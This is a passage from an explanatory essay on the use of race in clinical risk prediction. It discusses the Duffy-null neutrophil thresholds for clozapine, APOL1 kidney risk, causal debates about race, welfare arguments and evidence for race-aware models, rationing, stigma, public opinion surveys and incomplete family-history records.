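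*The Admixture Structure and Genetic Variation of the Archipelago of Cape Verde* similarly separated ancestry from skin colour. Islanders with darker skin had less education, lower-status jobs and fewer household amenities, but islanders' share of West African ancestry was not significantly associated with any of these. If race predicts a disease because of how people react to skin colour, an ancestry test would be a poor replacement for race.

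### The Duffy-null variant and low neutrophil counts

Ancestry is itself a stand-in for the particular genes that affect the body. A well-understood example is the count of neutrophils, the white blood cells that attack bacteria. According to *Genome-Wide Association Study of White Blood Cell Count in 16,388 African Americans*, African Americans have white cell and neutrophil counts 10–20% lower than European Americans. Reich, Nalls and colleagues (2009), in *Reduced Neutrophil Count in People of African Descent*, traced the lower neutrophil count to a variant of a single gene.

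People with two copies of the variant are called Duffy-null, because their red blood cells lack a protein called the Duffy antigen. Experiments in mice suggest that without this protein on red cells, neutrophils leave the blood more readily and settle in the tissues. A blood sample then contains fewer of them, although the body may have a normal number in total. Duffy-null people don't get more infections. The variant probably became common in much of Africa because it partly protects against one kind of malaria.

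*The Duffy-null genotype and risk of infection* compared people within the same racial group, using data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Black participants with the Duffy-null genotype averaged 2.82 billion neutrophils per litre of blood, compared with 4.43 billion for those without it, a difference of 1.61 billion. Among participants of other ethnicities, the difference was 1.72 billion. The genotype therefore makes a similar difference to the count whatever the person's race.

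Race is a poor guide to the Duffy-null genotype. About 60–65% of African Americans have it, according to *Frequency of benign neutropenia among Black versus White individuals*. *Incidence of Typical Neutrophil Count With Fy(a-b-) Status Among Hematology Referrals* describes 78 patients referred to a specialist for low neutrophil counts. The count fitted the Duffy-null pattern in 41 of the 53 Black patients, 5 of the 10 Hispanic patients and 1 of the 8 white patients. If the specialists had used a lower threshold for Black patients only, they would have applied it wrongly to 12 of them and failed to apply it to 9 other patients who needed it.

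Such errors matter for patients who take clozapine, the only drug licensed in Britain for schizophrenia that hasn't responded to other drugs. Clozapine occasionally destroys a patient's neutrophils, so British patients must have regular blood tests. Patients whose neutrophil count falls in the "red" range must stop the drug at once. Two red counts on consecutive days put the patient on a national list of people who should not restart it. A Duffy-null patient can end up on the list even if the drug has done no harm.

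Specialists can lower the thresholds by 0.5 billion per litre once they have recognised the cause, but at one large London service recognising it took an average of 8.8 years. Murtough, Stellakis and colleagues (2026), in *ACKR1/Duffy‐null genotype testing for clozapine*, therefore recommend offering a genetic test, which each patient needs only once, to everyone who starts clozapine. They advise against choosing whom to test by self-reported ethnicity. They estimate that testing would identify 129 Duffy-null patients in its first year and save between about £43,000 and £728,000. A wrong guess from race could keep a Duffy-null patient on the standard threshold and deny them an effective drug, or put another patient on the lower threshold and delay the warning that their neutrophils are falling dangerously low.

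Researchers have not yet settled what neutrophil count is normal for a Duffy-null person. *Establishing Reference Intervals for White Blood Cell and Absolute Neutrophil Counts* reports a median of 1.45 billion per litre in 122 Duffy-null adults, just under the usual cut-off of 1.5 for a low count. But *Medical haematology trial eligibility and the Duffy null‐associated neutrophil count* (Tsiamita, Aiken and colleagues, 2025) cites an American group in which only 10% fell below 1.5. How the studies found their participants may explain some of the difference.

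### APOL1 and kidney disease

Black Americans are three to four times as likely as other Americans to develop kidney disease that isn't due to diabetes. Doctors used to blame most of it on high blood pressure. *Apolipoprotein L1 genetic testing, family history of hypertension, and kidney disease* describes how they have since linked much of it to two variants of the APOL1 gene. The variants protect against sleeping sickness and are almost absent in people without recent African ancestry.

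Only people with two risk copies of the APOL1 gene, one from each parent, have a clearly higher risk of kidney disease. *Protein-truncating variant in APOL3 increases chronic kidney disease risk* gives the frequencies of the two APOL1 risk variants in people of African ancestry as about 23% and 14%, so about 37% of APOL1 copies are risk copies. If people inherit their two copies independently, 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 14% will have two risk copies. *Molecular Mechanisms of APOL1-Associated Kidney Disease* reports a matching figure of 13–15% for African Americans.

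A worked example, with an invented disease, shows what race does in a model when a gene like this is the real cause. Suppose that 13% of a racial group carry the risky genotype and have a 7% risk of the disease, while everyone else has a risk of 1%. The group's average risk is

0.13 × 7% + 0.87 × 1% = 1.78%.

A model that uses only the patient's race will predict a 1.78% risk for everyone in the group. This is nearly twice the true risk for the 87% who are not carriers and about a quarter of the true risk for carriers. The model is still perfectly calibrated for the group, because 178 of every 10,000 people will fall ill, as it predicts, and 91 of those 178 will be carriers.

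If a clinic uses the race-based model and offers monitoring to anyone with a predicted risk of 2% or more, nobody will qualify. At a threshold of 1.5%, all 10,000 people will qualify, including 8,700 whose risk is no higher than in a group without the variant. With a model that includes the genotype, only the 1,300 carriers would qualify at either threshold. Adding race to that model would not improve its predictions, because in this example the groups differ only in how common the variant is.

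The real figures depend on the disease. *The APOL1 p.N264K variant is co-inherited with the G2 kidney disease risk* reports that two risk copies multiply the risk of certain kidney diseases by 7 to 30. If 13% of a group have a risk k times as high as everyone else's, the group's average risk is 1 + 0.13 × (k − 1) times that of a group without the variant. This is 1.78 at k = 7 and 4.8 at k = 30. A threefold to fourfold gap needs a k of about 16 to 24, so for some diseases APOL1 could account for all of it. But for kidney failure from any cause, *APOL1-Risk Genotype Induces Inflammatory and Hypoxic Gene Expression in Donor Kidneys* reports that the risk less than doubles. That would raise the group's average by at most 13%, so most of the gap would need other explanations, such as diabetes, poverty and poor access to care.

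Most people with two risk copies never develop the disease. Something else seems to be needed to trigger it, and HIV is one known trigger. Where such triggers are more common in one racial group, race could slightly improve a prediction even in a model that included the genotype.

The same gene is also relevant to kidney transplants. In *Towards Clinical AI Fairness*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2023) discuss a donor index that predicted a higher risk of failure for every kidney from a Black donor. They write that genetic differences may justify a higher average risk, but that it would be better to use the genetic factors themselves. Based on the figures above, about 87% of Black donors don't have the risky genotype, and the index predicted a higher risk for their kidneys too.

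### Can race be a cause at all?

In these two examples, a better question about a gene replaced the question "does race cause the difference?" Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether the question about race made sense. A causal effect of race is the result of changing race, and it is hard to say what that change would involve. It could mean a different skin colour, different parents or a different history.

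The statistician Paul Holland held that a cause must be something an experimenter could in principle assign, like a drug. In *Causation and Race*, Holland (2003) concludes that race is not a cause in this sense, but that it can help to show how the effects of real causes vary. The clozapine rule is a good example. Nobody can assign a patient's race, but scientists can remove the Duffy protein from a mouse's red cells and count its neutrophils. People can also choose to stop the drug at a fixed count, and race helps to show that this does more harm in a group where many patients are Duffy-null.

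Holland's rule fits discrimination less well. If a doctor gives a Black patient fewer painkillers than a white patient with the same injury, most people would say that race made the difference. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) recounts a similar test in American employment law, where the Supreme Court asks whether changing one thing, such as the employee's sex, would have changed the outcome. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, the philosopher Naftali Weinberger points out that experiments on discrimination change a signal of race, rather than race itself. For example, researchers can send doctors identical case notes with different photographs and compare the prescriptions. This reconciles the claim about painkillers with Holland's rule, but it helps little with a disease that develops over decades, because no single signal produces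 the disease.

The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson suggest imagining a change to something other than race, such as income. A regression coefficient for race, adjusted for income, then estimates how much of the health gap between two groups would remain if they had the same distribution of incomes. On this reading, equalising socioeconomic status over the life course would remove about half of the gap in self-rated health, reducing it from 0.546 to 0.265. The estimate is reliable only if nothing besides socioeconomic status explains why richer people are healthier. VanderWeele and Robinson add in *How to Reduce Racial Disparities?* (2014) that the meaning of the coefficient depends on when in life researchers measure socioeconomic status. Adjusting for childhood conditions estimates the gap that would remain if both groups had the same start in life, while adjusting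 for adult income also removes any part of the gap that comes from the effect of discrimination at work on that income.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of elements, such as skin colour, neighbourhood and ancestry, that researchers can study one at a time. They propose two kinds of study. One exposes people to a racial cue, like the photographs in the case notes. The other compares members of the same racial group who differ in one element, as the UK Biobank comparison did with the Duffy variant. The results from Puerto Rico and Cape Verde also support the idea, since skin colour and ancestry had different associations there.

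Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object that some of the sticks cannot be separated. Causal graphs assume modularity, which means that one can change one arrow without changing the others. Their main example is Catholicism. Attending Mass and believing in the Pope's authority are part of what being Catholic is, so a graph should not show them as its effects. If they all disappeared, there would be no unchanged category of "Catholic" left to have effects. They argue that race and sex are similar. Segregation, poverty and other people's expectations help make a racial category what it is, so they are not effects of a trait that would exist without them.

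In health, this objection applies most strongly to the VanderWeele–Robinson reading. The 0.265 points that remain after adjustment were estimated in a society where race and income are linked. If incomes really became equal, employers and doctors might see race differently, and the remaining gap could shrink or change in some other way. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that imagining such a world can settle whether a practice is discriminatory in the actual one.

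Their objection has much less force for small changes, and almost none for genes. Giving one family a better flat won't alter what it means to be Black in America, so a housing experiment can still measure the effect of housing on health. Nobody is treated as Black because of their Duffy type, so the social category would stay the same if the variant disappeared.

In *Race as a Cause*, the philosopher James Woodward (2026) takes a position between these views. He agrees that claims about race as a cause are often too unclear to assess and that they violate modularity, but he defends causal analysis of the specific mechanisms that disadvantage some racial groups. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race* argues instead that one can coherently imagine an individual having a different race even if race is socially constructed, but it too treats an estimated effect of race as a starting point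 for finding mechanisms.

A clinical model's predictions can be accurate whether or not race is a cause of the disease, so the dispute over whether it is one doesn't affect calibration. It does affect how someone can defend using race in the model. "Race causes this disease" seems a weak reason until someone can name the mechanism, and once they can, it may be possible to measure that mechanism instead of race.

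### Using social conditions in place of race

When race predicts an outcome through social conditions, the obvious replacement for it is a measure of those conditions. Tang, London and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* that fairness research should routinely measure them. They use "social determinant" for a condition of a place or institution that everyone there shares, such as school funding or air quality. A zip code doesn't count, because it only labels an area and can't itself be improved the way the area's air can.

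People of the same race and sex can differ widely in income and medical care. Among African American women in California, the median income was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. In the records of an American hospital system, white women in poor areas had their first screening mammogram over three years later on average than white women in rich areas, although the same guideline applied to both. In a simulation where women in poor areas were screened at the same ages as women in rich areas, the number of cancers found early rose from 1,367 to 1,461 per 10,000 screenings. Tang and colleagues don't claim that deprivation caused the delay.

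Tang and colleagues also consider the opposing view that the causal effect of race already includes all this, as it does on any causal graph with an arrow from race to residence. Many epidemiologists draw the graph this way. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* quotes two who place social position "downstream" of race in a racially stratified society, so that adjusting for it could hide part of the effect of race. Tang and colleagues answer that changing a person's race is not the same as changing a neighbourhood, and that many local conditions don't result from the race of any individual who lives there.

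Each side is partly right, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that living in a polluted district raises the risk of asthma from 8% to 13%, and that 60% of one racial group and 40% of another live in such districts. The groups' average risks are then 11% and 10%. The effect of race through pollution is 1 percentage point, which is the difference in exposure (0.2) multiplied by the effect of exposure (5 points). The effect of race therefore includes pollution, but nobody could work out the 5 points from the 1 point alone. If the two groups were equally exposed, race would have no effect through pollution, even though pollution would still harm both groups. A model with the exposure would separate patients by 5 points, compared with 1 point for a model with race.

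So the reply works for explaining the average gap between groups, but Tang and colleagues are right about predicting an individual's risk or deciding what to change. Their proposal is hard to carry out, though. Mhasawade, Zhao and Chunara (2020), in *Machine Learning in Population and Public Health*, note that people often use race because the underlying factors are unknown or unmeasured. An area's average can also be badly wrong for some residents, such as a poor family in a rich district.

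A variable labeled a "social determinant" can also stand in for race. Tang and colleagues' definition of the term includes the racial composition of a zip code area. They want such measures used to audit injustice, not to substitute for race, but in a segregated city, a developer who removed race from a model and added that variable would change very little.

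## If race improves a prediction, is that reason enough to use it?

Doctors often have a patient's race on file but not the income, exposures or genes that it stands in for. Some economists argue that doctors should then use race whenever it improves the prediction, even if nobody knows why. Their mathematics is sound, so anyone who disagrees has to reject one of their assumptions or point to a harm they left out. That harm would have to outweigh what patients gain from the better prediction, which is little for most decisions.

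### The argument from patient welfare

In *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022) imagine a doctor who must choose between two treatments, one of which may be no treatment, without knowing whether the patient is ill. The doctor always uses some facts about the patient, x, such as age and blood pressure, and can choose whether to use one more, z, which here is race.

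1. Among all patients with the same x, the chance of disease is p(x). Among those who also share the same race, it is p(x, z). The first is an average of the second across the racial groups.
2. A doctor who ignores race picks the treatment with the highest expected welfare at p(x) and gives it to everyone with that x.
3. A doctor who uses race picks the best treatment at p(x, z) for each group. Giving everyone the same treatment is still an option, so no group can do worse on average.
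4. A group does strictly better if its best treatment differs from the one that the first doctor would have given to everybody.

The total gain is the share of patients whose treatment changes, multiplied by the average gain to each of them.

Each of these steps holds even if race is neither a cause of the disease nor a biological category. Manski (2021), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, compares race to a family history of breast cancer. Relatives share genes and surroundings, and doctors use the family history without knowing how much each contributes. He concludes that leaving race out would harm patients of all races. More exactly, it can't help any group, and it harms the groups in which including race would change some patients' treatment.

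The proof assumes that the doctor knows the true probabilities, that the outcome is the disease itself and not an unreliable record of it, and that treating one patient doesn't affect another. It also assumes that the aim is to maximise the total welfare of patients, however unequally they share it.

An invented example shows how the gain arises. Two groups are the same size and look the same on every other fact the doctor has. Without treatment, 6% of the first group and 10% of the second will develop heart disease. Treating someone who would have developed it provides 1 unit of benefit, but the side effects, expense and trouble of treating anyone subtract 0.075 units. Treatment is therefore worthwhile for people whose risk is above 7.5%.

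A doctor who ignores race puts every patient's risk at the average of 8% and treats everyone. Among 10,000 patients, this produces 800 units of benefit and 750 of harm, a net benefit of 50. A doctor who uses race treats only the 5,000 patients in the second group, which produces 500 units of benefit and 375 of harm, a net benefit of 125. The formula gives the same difference of 75, since half the patients are treated differently and each of them gains 0.075 − 0.06 = 0.015 units on average.

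All of this gain goes to the first group, whose members avoid a treatment that on average does them more harm than good. The second group gets the same treatment whether or not the doctor considers race. If the threshold were 9%, a doctor who ignored race would treat nobody, and only the second group would gain if the doctor considered it.

### How much patients gain in practice

*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) estimated the gain from using race in three clinical decisions: whether to offer a statin to prevent heart disease, drugs to prevent breast cancer, or a CT scan to look for lung cancer. For the first two, the researchers used data on adults from NHANES, a national health survey, between 2011 and 2018. For lung cancer, they used data on about 54,000 participants in a screening trial that enrolled people from 2002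 to 2004. About 90% of the trial participants were white, so the researchers reweighted the data to match the age, sex and race of Americans between 40 and 80.

They started with a recommended race-aware model for each disease, which takes race as an input. For heart disease, this was the 2013 equations, which now have a race-free successor. They then made a race-unaware version of each model by averaging over race, which statisticians call marginalisation. For lung cancer, for example, they calculated each person's risk four times, as if the person were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian, and kept everything else the same. They averaged the four results, weighting each by how common that group is among people with the same other risk factors. They scored the decisions with the same rule as in the invented example, which adds 1 unit for each person treated who has the disease and subtracts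 the threshold for every person treated, whether or not they have it.

| | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold | 7.5% | 1.67% | 2% |
| Decisions that stay the same | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Extra net benefit with race, per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |
| Average gain per changed decision (calculated from the rows above) | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

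Without race, the models were badly calibrated for some groups, underestimating Black people's risks of heart disease and lung cancer and overestimating Asian people's risks of breast and lung cancer. Even so, no racial group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 people from adding race to any of the three models.

The gain was 75 in the invented example and 2.0 for heart disease, mostly because race changed more of the decisions in the example. There, everyone in a group has the same risk and the threshold lies between the two groups' risks, so half of all decisions depend on race. Among real patients, age, smoking and blood pressure spread the risks widely. Most people are so far above or below the threshold that race can't move them across it, and only about 2% of the decisions about statins changed.

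For breast and lung cancer, the gain per changed decision is also much smaller than the 0.015 units in the example. The benefits and drawbacks of treatment are equal at the threshold, so patients close to it have very little to gain or lose from a changed decision.

Together, these two effects make small errors nearly harmless. Suppose a race-unaware model puts a group's risks 1 percentage point too low, and 2% of the group have predictions between 6.5% and 7.5%. These patients miss a treatment they should have, but because their true risks are between 7.5% and 8.5%, each loses only about 0.005 units on average, and the group loses 1 unit per 10,000 people. The loss grows with the square of the error. If the predictions were 2 points too low, about twice as many patients would miss treatment and each would lose about twice as much, so the group would lose about 4 units per 10,000 people.

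Coots and colleagues assumed the race-aware models were accurate, and they couldn't retrain the race-unaware ones with extra inputs that might have compensated for leaving out race. Both limitations tend to make race look more useful than it is. But a small average gain adds up in a large population. A gain of 2.0 units per 10,000 adults comes to 20,000 units among 100 million adults, which is as much good as treating 20,000 future heart patients with no downside.

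In diabetes screening, adding race also improved predictions but left most recommendations unchanged. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, studied about 18,000 adults. Among Asian Americans given a 1% risk by a model that used only age and body mass index, about 2% had diabetes. Adding income, insurance, family history and several other factors did not correct this underestimate, but adding race largely did. Still, 84% of Asian patients, and between 93% and 97% of patients in the other groups, would get the same screening advice with or without race. If screening one person costs $100 in money and time, using race was worth about $1.50 per person overall, almost $8 for Asian patients and next to nothing for Black and Hispanic patients.

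Changing a model's inputs can also change many decisions without much effect on patients. When the developers of UTICalc, the infant infection calculator, replaced race with other inputs, the catheter recommendation changed for 34 of 112 Black children and 43 of 180 others. Anderson and colleagues found that the expected utility of the decisions was almost the same, at 0.9504 before the change and 0.9499 after. They derived these utilities from what insurers and patients pay for care, so the figures may miss some of what matters to a child or a parent.

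### Colorectal cancer: better calibration without a clear gain

The welfare argument is about true probabilities, but developers have to estimate them from limited data. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) compared models built from the records of 4,230 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer at Kaiser Permanente in Southern California. The models predicted whether the cancer would return within three years, which can help doctors decide how closely to follow a patient. One model left race out, while another included it and let its effect vary with the stage of the cancer.

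Leaving race out made the predictions worse for some groups, especially Black patients. The calibration slope for them was 1.51 without race and 1.09 with it. The ideal slope is 1. A higher slope means the predictions are too high for patients at low risk and too low for patients at high risk. Khor and colleagues also counted the recurrences that each model would miss because the patient's predicted risk was below 5%.

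| | Cancer returned within 3 years | Recurrences missed without / with race | Net benefit without / with race (% of the maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9.5% | 3.1% / 7.9% | 62.7 / 60.4 |
| Black | 13.8% | 8.3% / 7.0% | 72.5 / 70.9 |
| Hispanic | 13.0% | 12.0% / 9.2% | 65.2 / 66.2 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 12.5% | 10.0% / 1.6% | 65.7 / 67.5 |
| All patients | 11.2% | 7.2% / 7.3% | 65.4 / 64.6 |

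Including race hardly changed the total share of missed recurrences, but it led the model to miss more in white patients and fewer in everyone else. The model also gave more false alarms in the other groups. Among Asian and Pacific Islander patients whose cancer did not return, the share with a predicted risk above the 5% threshold rose from 64% to 82%.

Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures, such as calibration. But net benefit rose only for Hispanic and Asian patients and fell slightly overall. For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely without a model achieved 67.5% of the maximum net benefit, more than the model did with or without race.

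These results don't contradict the proof, because every extra term in a model adds estimation error. With only 554 Black and 490 Asian or Pacific Islander patients, that error can cancel the gain. Fitting a separate model for each racial group made the ranking of patients worse, with an AUC of 0.73 instead of 0.75. The study is good evidence that leaving race out harmed calibration, but only weak evidence about whether including it would improve care, because the differences in net benefit are small enough to be due to chance.

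### When a high score wins a scarce treatment

A patient deciding whether to take a statin wants an accurate risk estimate and gains nothing from one that is too high or too low. Paulus and Kent call this kind of prediction non-polar. A prediction is polar if one end of the scale is always better for the person. Someone who needs a donated organ or an intensive care bed wants a high priority score, accurate or not, and a parent being screened for child abuse wants a low one.

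Paulus and Kent support using race in non-polar predictions when it improves them, but they think polar predictions raise questions of fairness that greater accuracy doesn't resolve. They say it would be unethical for a bank to use race even if it helped predict who would default, and they presume the same is true of rationed care. To make polar decisions fairer, they say, developers can restrict the inputs to well-established causes of the outcome or adjust the results to share the resource more evenly between groups.

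But race can also make the largest difference to patients when treatment is rationed. Coots and colleagues imagine a shortage in which only people with a heart risk above 12%, the riskiest quarter, can get statins. Using race would then gain Black patients about 80 units per 10,000 people, on top of the 533 from the race-unaware model. The gain is large because the cut-off is now far above 7.5%, the risk at which benefits and costs are equal. Suppose that a Black patient's true risk is 13% but a race-unaware model puts it at 11%. Normally the patient would get a statin anyway. In the shortage, the patient misses a treatment worth 0.13 − 0.075 = 0.055 units, eleven times the average loss when the predictions were 1 point too low.

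Losses to other patients would offset some of the 80 units, because the race-aware model would also move some white, Hispanic and Asian patients below 12%, and they would lose a drug that would have helped them. One defense of this transfer is that the drug goes to the people at highest risk. Many American states reasoned this way during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they used race in deciding who would get scarce treatments, under the principle of "equal treatment for equal risk".

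The analogy with lending is weaker here than Paulus and Kent suggest. A bank that used race would usually refuse loans to a group that already has less money, but a hospital that used race in this example would give more to a group with more disease. In other cases, using race lowers a disadvantaged group's priority, as critics said the older kidney equation did for Black patients who needed a transplant. Kent is an author of both papers, and the later one is less categorical about rationing and recommends more caution both in including race and in omitting it.

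Some models are polar in one use and non-polar in another. Paulus and Kent point out that doctors use the same estimate of kidney function to set drug doses, where the patient wants accuracy, and to rank patients for transplants, where the patient wants priority. A hospital would have to consider each decision separately, and might reasonably use race in one and not the other.

### Stigma and belief in biological race

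The best-known objection is that a race field in a risk calculator encourages doctors and patients to think of races as biologically different and adds to the stigma that some groups already face. Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023) argue in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* that algorithms that use race as a proxy for biology have led to inappropriate and unjust treatment of minority groups. They want clinical tools to take account of social and environmental conditions, including racism.

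Manski replies that a doctor who uses race to predict disease needn't take any position on whether race is biological or social. That is logically correct, but the objection is that people may draw the wrong conclusion from a calculator even if its developers did not. Manski also considers the objection that many patients find the use of race offensive, though he knew of no research on how many do. He calls their fear understandable, but thinks it would be a serious mistake to let it stop efforts to make predictions more accurate. He says anyone who wants to leave race out should explain why the social benefit is greater than the harm to patients' care.

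For many decisions, the harm to patients' care is small enough that this burden is fairly light. For heart disease, the gain is 2.0 units per 10,000 people, or 1 unit per 5,000. If using race made one future heart patient in every 5,000 people distrust the doctor enough to refuse a statin, the harm would roughly cancel the gain. These studies don't show whether it has that effect. Coots and colleagues similarly conclude that the clinical benefit of using race in diabetes predictions may not justify it if it reduces trust in medicine. A shortage changes the balance because the gain to a high-risk group can be many times larger.

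### Crude categories

Racial categories are broad, and many people don't fit any of them. One respondent quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* calls race a "dynamic, sociopolitical category" and objects to its use as a proxy. Manski and colleagues answer that a variable can be useful without being accurate. They cite osteoporosis researchers who compare race to self-reported drinking. People tend to understate how much they drink, but their answers still help predict fractures if the understatement is consistent.

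In the two-group example, using race can still help when some records are wrong. Suppose clerks record a fifth of each group's members as belonging to the other group. The recorded groups then have risks of 6.8% and 9.2%, which are still on opposite sides of the 7.5% threshold. Treating only the second recorded group gives a net benefit of 85 per 10,000, compared with 125 with perfect records and 50 without race. But if clerks misrecord more than 37.5% of each group, treating only the second recorded group is worse than ignoring race.

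The reply is weakest when a model's builders and users classify patients differently. Manski and colleagues admit that their proof doesn't directly cover this case. A patient with one Black and one white parent might be recorded as Black at one hospital and multiracial at another, and get a different risk estimate from each. Khor and colleagues left patients recorded as multiracial or "other" out of their analysis because there were too few, so their models have no tested estimates for these patients.

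### Treating an injustice as a fixed fact

If racism has made a group sicker, a model that takes the group's higher risk as given may seem to accept the injustice. The health economist Andrew Briggs, replying to Manski, agrees that the best decisions use every variable associated with the outcome, but says that race "is not the same as every other covariate in our arsenal" because it stands in for many other factors, often social ones.

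Manski and colleagues answer with a two-period model. In the first period, society can pay for prevention, such as better housing, cleaner air or laws against discrimination. Prevention is worthwhile if it improves patients' later welfare by more than it costs. In the second, a doctor meets a patient whose risk already reflects what society did or failed to do, and the best treatment is the one that suits that risk. In their example, a man with diabetes has an insurer that refuses to pay for modern insulin. His doctor should prescribe an older kind that he can afford, and can campaign outside the consultation for better insurance.

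Better prediction is a good reason to use race when the patient's risk is real and an accurate prediction leads to better care. It is a much weaker reason when doctors' own decisions help produce the outcome. Paulus and Kent describe models that predict which patients in intensive care will die. If some hospitals give up on treatment earlier, the kinds of patients they see will have more deaths in the data. A model trained on these deaths will give similar patients a worse prognosis, which may persuade doctors to withdraw their treatment early too. This violates the two-period model's requirement that the risk be fixed when the doctor meets the patient.

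Removing race may not solve this problem, because the biased outcomes stay in the data. Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, although they oppose race correction. Race can also help correct for records that are less complete for one group, which is a separate argument for using it. Licoppe and colleagues, whose network predicted hospital admissions, suggest that race may be more appropriate for checking whether a model is fair than for making the prediction.

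A model can also accurately predict the wrong outcome. As Coots and colleagues note, Black women in the United States develop breast cancer less often than white women but are 40% more likely to die of it. A race-aware model of who will develop the disease would therefore direct less prevention to a group in which more women die of it. Doctors could follow the welfare argument and avoid this mistake by valuing prevention more because of the higher death rate, but the simple rule of 1 unit per case leaves that rate out.

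Some critics care about the gap between groups as well as the total amount of health. Manski and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a treatment whose best dose differs by race. A dose t gives Black patients a health score of 8 − (t − 4)² and white patients one of 10 − (t − 2)². If each group gets its best dose, 4 for Black patients and 2 for white patients, the scores are 8 and 10. A common dose of 3.5 closes the gap, but only by reducing both scores to 7.75. A common dose of 2 keeps white patients' score at 10 but reduces Black patients' score to 4.

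Treating everyone the same can therefore widen gaps in health, and closing those gaps can leave everyone worse off. The numbers are invented, so they don't show how often either happens. Manski and colleagues accept that people who dislike inequality for its own sake may prefer a smaller gap to more total health, but they ask critics to say openly how much health they would give up to narrow the gap.

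### What the public thinks

Manski wrote that he knew of no research on how many Americans object to the use of race, and there were no large surveys at the time. Diao, Movva and colleagues later surveyed American adults online, in September 2024, and analysed 1,750 responses, weighted to represent the country (*Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms*, 2025). About 80% preferred that their doctor use all available information, including race, and 20% preferred that the doctor leave race out. The share who wanted race left out was higher among Black (29%) and Hispanic (30%) respondents than among Asian and white respondents (17% each).

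The wording may have contributed to the large majority, because few people would want a doctor to ignore useful information. The result was closer when people were asked more bluntly whether a doctor should never use the respondent's race, with 22% agreeing, 50% disagreeing and the rest taking neither side.

Adibi, Le and colleagues (2026) surveyed 994 people in 43 countries in January 2026 for *Multinational Public Opinion on Race, Ethnicity, and Algorithmic Reform in Medicine*. They recruited volunteers through an online platform and set quotas for ten racial and ethnic groups, so the sample is diverse but doesn't represent any country's population. Only 13% agreed that doctors should never use race or ethnicity. For calculators of lung function, kidney function and heart risk, 40% to 48% preferred the version with race and 17% to 28% preferred the version without it. However, 22% to 43%,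 depending on the calculator, did not think its racial categories represented them well.

Respondents in both surveys accepted race more readily than the social measures that might replace it. In the American survey, 9% were uncomfortable with race in a hypothetical cancer calculator, compared with 22% for zip code and 39% for income. In the multinational survey, 75% were comfortable with race or ethnicity and 47% with a postal code. A social measure can still be medically better than race even if patients like it less, but developers can't assume that patients will trust it more.

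Specialists may be less inclined than the public to use race. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, compare the multinational survey of the public with a survey of 66 American lung specialists. Of the public sample, 40% preferred the race-specific lung equations and 28% the race-averaged ones. Among the specialists, 9% recommended the race-specific equations and 64% the race-averaged ones. The comparison is only a rough guide because the specialists were few, all worked in one country, and probably knew far more about what the equations do.

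In the American survey, far fewer people were uncomfortable with a doctor using their race if the doctor explained how and why (8%) than if the doctor used it without asking (31%). Only 9% said anyone had ever told them that their race had played a part in a medical decision.

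## Can race correct for medical records that mean different things in different groups?

A blank under "family history of cancer" may mean that none of the patient's relatives had cancer, that no doctor asked, or that the patient doesn't know. If doctors ask one racial group less often, a blank is a weaker sign of low risk in that group, and a model that includes race can adjust for this. Race serves here only as a clue to how complete the record is, so the adjustment doesn't depend on any biological difference between groups.

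Family histories are less complete for some groups. Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, examined the records of 522,105 primary care patients in two American health systems. In Utah, 42.8% of white patients and 17.3% of Black patients had a family history of cancer on file. In New York, the figures were 33.8% and 24.4%. Some of the others had no relatives with cancer, but 46% of Utah's Black patients had no family history of any disease on file, compared with 29% of its white patients.

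### How a missing entry changes the meaning of a record

Suppose two groups each have 10,000 people, 2,000 of whom have a parent or sibling who had bowel cancer. In both groups, 3% of people with such a relative develop bowel cancer over ten years, compared with 1% of everyone else. The only difference is that the second group's records are missing half of the family histories.

| | Complete records | Half of family histories missing |
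|---|---|---|
| Family history on record | 2,000 people, 60 cancers (3%) | 1,000 people, 30 cancers (3%) |
| No family history on record | 8,000 people, 80 cancers (1%) | 9,000 people, 110 cancers (1.22%) |
| Predicted risk with none on record, model without race | 1.12% | 1.12% |
| Predicted risk with none on record, model with race | 1% | 1.22% |

A model without race predicts too high a risk for people with no recorded family history in the first group and too low a risk for those in the second. A model with race gets both averages right if it includes an interaction between race and family history, a term that lets the weight of family history differ between the groups. It needs this term because a recorded history triples the risk in the first group but multiplies it by only 2.45 in the second.

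The correction is crude, because the model still doesn't identify which 1,000 of the 9,000 people have an affected relative. It gives all 9,000 a risk of 1.22%, although the true risk is 3% for those 1,000 and 1% for the other 8,000. If doctors recommended screening at 1.2%, they would screen the entire second group. Asking the 9,000 people about their relatives would be much better.

### Family history and colorectal cancer

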